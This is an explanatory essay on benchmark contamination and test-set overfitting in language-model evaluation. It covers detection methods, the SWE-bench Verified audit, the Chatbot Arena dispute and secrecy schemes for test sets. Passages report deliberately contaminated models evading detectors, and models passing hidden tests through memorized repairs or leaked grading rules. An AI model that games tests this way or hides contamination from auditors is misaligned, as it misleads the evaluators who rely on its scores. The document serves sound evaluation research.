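The oldest method looks for text that a benchmark shares with the training data. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) searched for matching runs of eight tokens and flagged a test sentence if the longest match covered more than 70% of it. About 10% of their translation examples were already in the public data they planned to use. This method requires access to the training data, so only the developer can use it on a commercial model. It also misses paraphrases and translations. Detectors that examine the model instead of the data can also have trouble with rewording (*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, 2026).

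Benchmark authors can make the search easier by placing a canary string, a unique marker, in every test file. Developers can then remove any document that contains the marker, and outsiders can check whether they did by asking the finished model to complete the marker. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022. The blog post *reasons to care about canary strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro among the models that can reproduce the BIG-bench string.

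A model may be able to recite the canary string because it trained on a page that contained the string but no test items, such as an article about benchmarks. It may also have trained on the test and be unable to recite the string, if someone had removed it from those copies. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary strings. It looks for the text of the benchmark questions instead, which also catches copies without the string. The post favors using both methods, which seems sensible, since each catches documents that the other misses.

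Outsiders can also check whether a model can reproduce parts of a test that they haven't shown it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tried this on four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, and let it continue writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote the next questions in the test file in the right order, with their answers and a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval programming problems in this way, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek's base model.

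Long exact matches like these leave little doubt that the model saw the test, but it is much harder to work out how much that changed its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marks every recited item as wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average on 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four models. This sets $s_{\text{clean}}$ to zero, which assumes the model would have failed every question it can recite if it hadn't seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%, and the lower score is a poor guide to how well it can program. In our example with 40 leaked questions, the same method would subtract 19 points for a leak that added 5.

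The same paper looked for hidden grading rules in the output of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, its list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though the task doesn't mention any. In normal use, the model stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so on one. A language model counted these cases, and a good musician could roughly guess the ranges, so the individual cases are less certain than ERNIE's recitations. They also don't show whether anybody deliberately trained on the tests.

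If a model doesn't recite anything, statistical methods can look for weaker signs of a leak. One method compares the published order of a benchmark's questions with shuffled orders. If the model assigns a higher probability to the published order, it was trained on the file, but *Excess Separability* points out that this test misses items that reached the model one at a time. The test also requires the model's word probabilities, which commercial APIs rarely provide.

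*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting whether a model has seen a text before, using only the model's output. The model predicts the next word of the text twice, once with similar passages in front of it and once without. The extra passages usually help with unfamiliar text but can disrupt the recall of memorised text. On 11 open models, the method distinguished datasets the models had seen from ones they hadn't with an accuracy of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was unreliable on commercial APIs. Two Claude models mostly replied to the text instead of continuing it, and models from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek showed no clear difference between older material and control texts from 2026.

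A developer that wanted to hide a leak would probably succeed. Wang, Li and colleagues tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated, and the best scored 0.89 on the same scale. A short round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on clean questions made the detectors less accurate, but the model kept most of its inflated score. When the researchers instead contaminated an existing reasoning model in a final round of training, almost all the detectors did little better than guessing.

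Comparison by date needs only the model's answers. The evaluator tests the model on items from before and after the end of its training data and looks for lower scores on the newer ones. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) cites GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. Such a drop suggests a leak, but newer problems may be harder, and developers don't always disclose when their training data ends. The check would also miss a new question based on old source material.

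### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known leak investigation of 2026 concerned SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the repair. The model's repair is then checked with hidden tests that accompanied the original human repair. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

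Part of the problem was faulty tests. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In about 49, only repairs written in a particular way could pass the tests. One task, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task's description. In about 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining seven or so had other faults.

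The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 59.4% of the 138 audited, but only 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362. The rate among those is probably lower, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model struggled with, and faulty tests are one cause of that.

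These faults make leaks help models more, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that would be unfair to one that hasn't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized this setting from a later release of the software. If memorization explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score, about as much as the benchmark's best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

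OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether three frontier models remembered the repairs: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task, its correct repair and its tests, and could use up to 15 turns per task to try different prompts. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the replies contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its prompts. People reviewed the strongest examples that OpenAI published. All three models reproduced some repairs or task details.

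Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 produced the correct condition after a hint that described the bug, but a good programmer given that hint might have written the same line. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but those lines were in the public software before the repair, so the model could have learned them without seeing the benchmark. Gemini received only the task's identification number and returned a close version of the task's description and the exact repair with its line numbers. That is much harder to explain without a leak, though the source could have been the benchmark or the project's public records.

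OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, chose which models to test and used its own model to question them. The Decoder also suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. However, OpenAI reported leaks in its own model and criticised a benchmark it had built, and outsiders can try the published prompts themselves. The audit is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled or estimate how many points the leaks added, so the results can't show which developer benefited most.

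OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same probing found fewer and milder leaks in that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. OpenAI also advised benchmark authors to password-protect published files, and developers to filter strictly for canary strings.

### Experiments that plant test items

Researchers can measure how a leak affects a score by training otherwise similar models with and without test items in the data and comparing the results. The models trained without the items provide $s_{\text{clean}}$, which nobody can observe for a commercial model.

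Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on data containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test, but at around 100 copies they jumped to the maximum. Contamination was measurable even without a real gain in scores, because a single copy made the official solutions more predictable to almost all the models than unlimited clean training would have, by the researchers' estimate.

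Fewer copies are enough to raise scores on multiple-choice tests, probably because the model only has to recognise the right option. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in training data. Four copies of each question raised a mid-sized model's accuracy by about 15 points. The gain can fade if training continues on fresh text. In a larger model, OLMo-7B, four copies added 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that models can forget leaked questions in this way.

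Commercial models are much larger than these and train on far more text, two differences that may have opposite effects on how much leaked tests inflate scores. Kocyigit and colleagues planted translation tests in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger model's score rose about 2.5 times as much, by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares a translation with a reference version. Copies spread evenly through training inflated the final score most. Even when there is proof that a commercial model trained on a test, the inflation could be negligible or very large, depending on the number of copies and when in training they appeared.

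When Kocyigit and colleagues leaked only the original sentences, or only the translations, the gains were small and inconsistent. This is mildly reassuring for our evaluator, who has sent the developers 200 questions but no answer key. But that reassurance applies only to accidental leaks, because a developer that wanted to train on the questions could get another model to answer them.

Auditors sometimes reword public questions and check whether a model's score drops. This would have fully exposed the leak in the experiment with MATH, where the whole gain vanished when the researchers changed either the wording or the numbers. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, got a different result when they fine-tuned four open models on 100 school arithmetic problems. Compared with problems that hadn't leaked, scores rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 on reworded versions that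 the models had never seen, so an auditor comparing the two versions would have seen only the 6-point difference. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such an audit misses about 76% of the leak's effect, with a wide interval of 50% to 113%.

The models in the MATH experiment were tiny and solved almost none of the problems without a leak, so they could probably do little more than copy. Commercial models can already do arithmetic and are more like those that Opoku and Banahene tested. So if a commercial model does equally well on reworded questions, that is only weak evidence that the originals didn't leak.

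Reworded copies in the training data can also inflate the score on the original questions. Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 5% of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with rewritten versions of murder mysteries from half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Olmo 3 then scored 66.4% on that half, while a version trained only on clean examples scored 50.0% on the whole test. The same experiment on another model gave noisier results. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 only on copies of half the test, its score rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half it had never seen.

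## Overfitting through repeated testing and selection

A score can also rise when no question has leaked. If a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, part of that result is luck. A developer who uses each score to guide the next version can also gradually fit the model to the hidden answers. Both can happen when the developer sees only the scores, so keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent them.

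### The best of many versions

Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 70%, and runs each one on our 200 questions. The scores will scatter around 70% with a standard error of 3.2 points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 76%, 6 points (1.87 × 3.2) above the true rate.

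Versions of one model usually get many of the same questions right, which makes the effect smaller. An easy set of questions raises all twenty scores together, and picking the highest gains nothing from luck that every version shares. If the results of any two versions correlate at $r$, the expected excess is

$$c_N \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-r}$$

where $c_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ independent draws, in standard deviations. For 200 questions and a true rate of 70%, this gives:

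| Versions tested | Excess if $r = 0$ | Excess if $r = 0.5$ | Excess if $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 2.6 |

Most of the inflation in the winning score comes from the first few versions. Running the winner again on the same questions removes the answer noise but not the item noise. On 200 new questions, its score would fall to 70% on average. Readers who see only the winning score can't correct for this because they don't know how many versions the developer tried.

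An honest ranking of different models has the same problem, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this "winner's curse" by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks, and then adjusts the scores at each rank. On our test, its method would draw 117 of the 200 questions at a time, 2,000 times. To check the correction, the researchers randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and measured them on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the correction removed most of the bias in the winner's score. Halving the number of tasks makes this bias about 1.4 times as large, so the correction is most important for small tests.

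### Learning hidden answers from scores

A developer who picks the best of twenty finished versions uses the scores only once. In adaptive testing, each score influences what the developer tries next, and the gain in score can be much larger.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with a contestant who knows none of the answers. Many machine-learning competitions publish the test questions but keep the answers secret. Contestants submit a list of answers and receive a score. Suppose all 200 of our questions had yes-or-no answers. The contestant submits many randomly filled answer sheets and keeps those that score at least 50%. The contestant then makes a final sheet by choosing, for each question, the most common answer among the kept sheets.

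The kept sheets average about 53%, so each one is slightly better than a coin toss on any given question. Because their errors are independent, a vote among them is more accurate than any single sheet. By our calculation, the final score would be about 65% with 100 random sheets and nearly 90% with 1,000. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain over chance grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of hidden answers. In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 answers. The final sheet's score rose on those 4,000 but stayed at 50% on the other 8,000.

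No AI company would submit random answers, but people can overfit to a test without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who is trying to be careful. The analyst has 10,000 training examples and a "holdout" of 10,000 more for checking results. Each example has 10,000 attributes and a label, all random, so no method can truly predict the label more than half the time. The analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, keeps only those whose correlation also appears in the holdout, and combines the best 500 into one predictor. The predictor scores over 63% on the holdout because the analyst used the holdout twice, first to choose the attributes and then to grade the result.

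### Rules that limit what a score reveals

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, tells contestants only about clear improvements. Let $e_t$ be the error rate of submission $t$, $R_{t-1}$ the best error rate released so far, and $\eta$ a fixed step. The Ladder replies with

$$R_t = \begin{cases} e_t \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } e_t < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

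If the step is 5 points and the best score so far is 70%, a submission that scores 73.5% gets the reply "70%" and one that scores 76% gets "75%". Random answer sheets almost never beat the best score by a full step, so the contestant can't tell the slightly lucky ones from the rest. The published score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are, which limits how much anyone can learn from it.

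With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden answers, the leaderboard's error is guaranteed to stay within a constant multiple of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. With 4,000 hidden answers, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises this bound by about 13%, while the gain from the voting attack on an ordinary leaderboard grows about tenfold. The bound is nearly worthless for a small test, because with 200 items and 100 submissions it is about 37 points before multiplying by the constant.

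A second version of the Ladder, which needs no fixed step, releases a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error in a paired comparison. In our earlier example, where that standard error was 3.3 points, the new model would have to lead by at least seven questions. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on the platform Kaggle under this rule, and the ranking hardly changed. The replay showed that the rule does little harm to an honest contest, but it couldn't show much benefit because that contest had little overfitting.

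Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, compares each result on the hidden set with the same result on the training set. If $A_{\text{train}}$ and $A_{\text{hold}}$ are the two accuracies and $T$ is a threshold, the reply is

$$\begin{cases} A_{\text{train}} & \text{if } |A_{\text{hold}} - A_{\text{train}}| \le T + \text{noise} \\ A_{\text{hold}} + \text{noise} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

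In the first case, the analyst learns only that the two results roughly agree. In the second, the analyst has overfitted to the training data and gets a correction with noise added, which uses up one unit of a fixed budget. Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that the analyst doesn't overfit too often. With a threshold of 4 points, it prevented the false 63% result in the simulation. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 attributes that really predicted the label, the analyst could still find a good predictor.

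Our evaluator couldn't do the same by splitting the 200 questions into 100 open and 100 hidden ones. Scores on the two halves would differ by more than 4 points about half the time by chance alone, which would soon use up the budget.

Kaggle relies mainly on limiting how often people can submit, and to a lesser extent on rounding scores. A submission limit directly caps $k$. With ten random sheets, the voting attack would reach only about 55% on our test, no better than picking the best of the ten. But contestants can get around a limit by opening more accounts, and the Ladder has the same weakness. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

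Rounding the reported scores gives limited protection. The proof that the attack works still applies when the scores are off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 7 percentage points for 200 questions. To stop the attack by rounding, the evaluator would have to make the scores too coarse to be of much use. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack on any realistic test.

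### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard without a fixed set of questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased variants there and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had ten. Singh and several co-authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

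To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less useful because its summary of findings puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points, while the main text gives about 50 points for twenty.

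LMArena, which runs the leaderboard and is now called Arena, rejected much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argued that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to put in. Its own analysis found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappeared as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

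A developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise. The margins of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. The two sides' evidence on luck is therefore fairly compatible, and both figures are well below 100 points.

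The rest of a large gain would have to come from real differences between variants. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that this part is harmless because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the developer then sells the variant it tested, but Meta's high score for Llama 4 belonged to an "experimental" version, not the public one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised for human preference. Arena also added the public version to the leaderboard. Repeated testing can also be unfair, since a developer with 27 attempts can overtake a slightly better rival that had only one.

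Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and allow each developer perhaps three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it began to mark the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until they had received enough votes after release. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), if a model gets a score shortly before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and get the results privately.

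Fresh votes are the right way to correct for luck because they work like new questions, but their effect depends on whether the old votes still count. If a score combines 3,000 votes from before release with 3,000 from after it, half of the original 11-point excess remains. Under the policy, outsiders don't learn how many variants a developer tried, so they can't estimate that excess.

Our evaluator is less exposed to this problem than Arena because it tests only models that are already on sale and publishes every result, so developers can't pick the version that happened to score best.

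### Heavily reused tests that held up

There is evidence that a test's scores often remain meaningful after years of competition on it, although theory suggests they shouldn't. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Ladder and reusable holdout papers, has worked on this evidence. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him as calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet when statisticians wanted them locked in a vault, and that this worked anyway.

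The strongest evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, which at first looks like severe overfitting.

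But the newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. The best model beat AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet test and by 28.2 on the new one. Across all the models, each point gained on an old test corresponded to a gain on the new version of about 1.1 points for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking hardly changed.

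Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, differing only in how readily human labellers had agreed that a picture showed the right object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test for the hardest version and 2.1 points higher for the easiest. The experiment can't exclude a form of overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would make the scores wrong but leave the ranking intact.

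Kaggle scores submissions on one part of the hidden answers during a contest and on another part at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". Both parts came from the same original test set, so any drop in scores is less likely to be due to a harder test than in the ImageNet comparison.

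### Do the explanations still apply?

Researchers have proposed several reasons for these results. Blum and Hardt suggest that people follow the Ladder without knowing it, because they pay attention only to a clear new record. Recht and colleagues add that ordinary training methods on a fixed dataset may produce too few kinds of model for anyone to find one that fits the test by accident. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes part of the protection to models making the same mistakes, which is the effect of $r$ in the table above. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that a score reveals less about the hidden answers when each question has many options, as in ImageNet.

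The size of the test probably explains a lot as well. The ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so a score of 75% has a standard error of 0.2 points. Even the best of a million independent and equally good models would score less than 1 point too high. On our 200-question test, the best of twenty versions would score 6 points too high. Many agent tests have fewer than 100 tasks, so the protection that size gave has largely gone.

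The Ladder explanation is also weaker for today's benchmarks, which often publish many scores at once. The Artificial Analysis index, for example, is published with a separate result for each of its benchmarks. A developer who cares about coding and one who cares about science can each see a different "new best" in the same table and learn something about the hidden answers from it. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the number of items needed to keep such a benchmark reliable can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. With enough criteria, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions. The researchers also deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks and showed that they were vulnerable, but did not establish how often ordinary development causes the same damage.

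Developers of language models also have more freedom than the ImageNet researchers did. They can change the training data as well as the method, and if a benchmark is public, they can study every item their model got wrong. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's training settings to the test is common practice in machine learning, perhaps because people assume the comparison is fair if everyone does it. The ranking may be fair even when all the scores are too high. According to the paper, nobody had previously isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison this way.

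AI agents that do machine-learning research can make far more attempts than a person would. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses a possible safeguard, which it credits to Arora and Zhang. If someone can describe the winning model briefly to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test, the model can't contain much information about the test's answers. For example, "the same network, trained twice as long" is easily short enough to pass this check, but a list of 300 special adjustments is too long.

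The older studies are good evidence that reuse alone doesn't ruin a large test that reports one score. They are much weaker evidence about small agent benchmarks, where a lead of 2 or 3 points could easily come from selection. A large improvement between generations of models is harder to explain by selection, especially if it also appears on tests the developer hasn't been using.

### Learning the format or the subject

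A developer can also raise a score by training a model on material that resembles the test. The model then does better on new questions of the same kind, so it has learned a real skill, but that skill may be much narrower than the benchmark's name suggests.

Singh and colleagues tested this by training three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with another language model as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the one with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data brought no general improvement.

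LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes and so can't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The size of the gain on the leaderboard is uncertain, and some of it might come from repetition, since 7.3% of December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January 2025. But Arena's users do have particular tastes that a developer could learn. For example, one released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

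New questions can separate these cases, as long as the evaluator writes two kinds:

| Why the score rose | New questions in the same format | New questions on the same ability in another format |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky selection, or fitting to particular items | The gain disappears | The gain disappears |
| Learning the test's format or narrow subject | The gain remains | Most of the gain disappears |
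| Greater general ability | The gain remains | The gain remains |

Whether the middle row counts as overfitting depends on what the evaluator says the test measures. Suppose our 200 questions are all multiple-choice questions on tax law. If the evaluator reports a score for "answering multiple-choice questions on tax law", a developer that trained for exactly that has earned its score. Calling the same score "legal reasoning" would be misleading, even though no question leaked and nobody selected a version that scored well by chance.

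## What can be withheld and what each choice protects against

New questions can expose overfitting only until developers see them. To delay this, evaluators withhold some or all of their questions, or only the answers, from the public and from the companies whose models they test.

### The argument for withholding

The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can tune a model only to items that they can see or infer.
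2. They can't see or infer the withheld items.
3. The withheld items measure the ability the evaluator cares about.
4. A model's score on the withheld items therefore reflects that ability.

The organisers of a 2026 session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, made a strong version of this claim, writing that if a model has never been exposed to a benchmark, "contamination becomes impossible by design". The conclusion follows from the three premises, but each of them is open to doubt.

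Developers can infer much about hidden items from public ones. Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI consists of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could prepare for the hidden puzzles without seeing any. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, most of the hidden ones would resemble puzzles the model had practised.

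The Foundation believes that leading models have had this kind of training, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt represented colours as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, but the model's reasoning correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model's training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles, which isn't surprising because more than a thousand are public. This doesn't show that any hidden puzzle leaked, or how much the training raised the score.

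Evaluators can make the hidden items less like the public ones, though this helps only partly. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, up from 0% without it, but still scored 0% on another game.

Once an evaluator sends withheld items to a commercial API, it can no longer claim that developers never see them. Published results can also expose items. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a benchmark with restricted access and deliberately avoided storing its questions. An automatic check before the data release still found 5,669 matches with the questions across 198 files, because the models had restated the questions in their reasoning. The paper's derived results were published openly, but access to the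 raw answers was restricted. An evaluator who withholds questions therefore can't publish full transcripts, even with the prompts removed.

Keeping questions secret also doesn't make them measure the right thing. A wrong answer key produces wrong results whether or not the question is public, and fewer people can notice the error when the question is hidden. FrontierMath, which had the 43% error rate mentioned earlier, was mostly private.

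If the test questions really stayed hidden, a high score can't come from memorising them, but it can still come from training on similar ones.

### Economic models of secrecy

Economists have studied similar problems, in which one party sets a test and another decides how to prepare for it. Truong and colleagues apply several of their models to benchmarks. The evaluator first chooses how to score, and the developer then decides where to direct its effort. A good score brings the developer rewards such as customers or investment.

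In a 2020 model by Braverman and Garg, people can change their characteristics, at a cost, to get a better result from an automatic classifier. Efficiency is the classifier's accuracy minus the total cost of these changes, and Braverman and Garg show that the most efficient classification rule must include some randomness. In a benchmark, a hidden test set that keeps changing would provide this randomness, since the same AI model could get a different score each time it was tested. A public test set would not, because the developer would know the questions in advance.

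Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied hidden weights. Suppose an index combines coding and law, and a developer has ten units of effort, each of which adds one point to either score. If the developer knows that coding has 80% of the weight, it puts everything into coding and gains 8 points on the index. If the evaluator instead announces that a coin toss will decide which subject gets 80% and which gets 20%, putting everything into coding gains either 8 points or 2, while splitting the effort evenly always gains 5.

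Both plans gain 5 points on average, so only a developer that dislikes risk has a reason to split its effort. The model therefore assumes that developers dislike risk, and also that they know better than the evaluator which subject is easier for them. Under those conditions, hiding the weights can work better than any rule the evaluator could announce.

An evaluator can also leave a rule undecided. Developers can try to guess a safety benchmark's secret pass mark, but not if nobody has chosen it yet. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) show that when some aspects of performance can't be verified, it is often best to leave some of the verifiable ones unspecified too.

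Secrecy can also backfire. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that a hidden classifier can be less accurate than an open one, particularly when its designer doesn't know what people believe about it. In a model by Bechavod and colleagues (2022), people share what they have learned about a hidden rule within their group, and some groups learn more than others. Developers with many past scores to study would have a similar advantage over a newcomer.

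The case for secrecy also depends heavily on whether developers prepare by gaming the test or by improving their models. If they would respond to a clear rule by building better models, hiding the rule wastes some of their effort. All these results are theorems about simplified agents and were not derived from the behaviour of AI companies. They give a reason to expect less gaming under secrecy, but no estimate of how much less.

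### Locked files, secret answers and samples

The mildest form of withholding is to encrypt the files. *QuArch* (2025), a test of reasoning about computer architecture, encrypts its answer files, and the harness decrypts them only in memory. Users must apply for access and agree that any model they use for grading will run on their own machines or come from a provider that guarantees not to train on what it receives.

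Encryption keeps the answers from accidentally entering training data scraped from the web, but it can't stop a user with the key from deliberately training on them. QuArch therefore also has a hidden subset, and researchers must submit their model for testing on it to appear on the leaderboard.

Kaggle keeps only the answers secret, so anyone can look for badly written questions, and contestants can take part without handing over their models. This protected tests better before developers could use another model to supply the answers.

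Another choice is to publish only samples. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, plans to publish ten to twenty grammar items per language, along with some translation items. Its makers wrote these items for the benchmark but never included them in the live test, so readers can judge the test's form and difficulty without seeing any scored item. A developer could still model a large practice set on the samples. *M-GATE* also offers to test unreleased models for developers. Unless it limits those tests or publishes every result, a developer could test many versions and release the one that scored highest by chance.

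### ARC Prize's public, semi-private and private sets

ARC Prize divides its items into three groups. The numbers for ARC-AGI-2 come from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which describes an attempt to solve the puzzles without a language model, and those for ARC-AGI-3 come from the ARC Prize Foundation:

| Set | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Who takes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,000 training puzzles and 120 test puzzles | 25 games | Anyone |
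| Semi-private | 120 puzzles | 55 games | Commercial models, through their APIs |
| Private | 120 puzzles | 55 games | Competition entries |

A semi-private set contains unpublished items that the evaluator sends to developers' APIs during tests. *ARC Prize Verified*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the rules for ARC Prize's set. Developers must agree not to retain the data. ARC Prize leaves web search off because a search query could carry part of a puzzle onto the internet. It tells developers not to use its tests for repeated rounds of improvement. Because it expects some leakage over time, it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

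The private puzzles have much stronger protection. For ARC-AGI-2, competitors submit software that has to solve 120 hidden puzzles within 12 hours on machines with no internet connection. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this set "theoretically free from leakage". But a commercial model that runs only on its developer's servers can't take an offline test, so such models are never tested on the best-protected puzzles.

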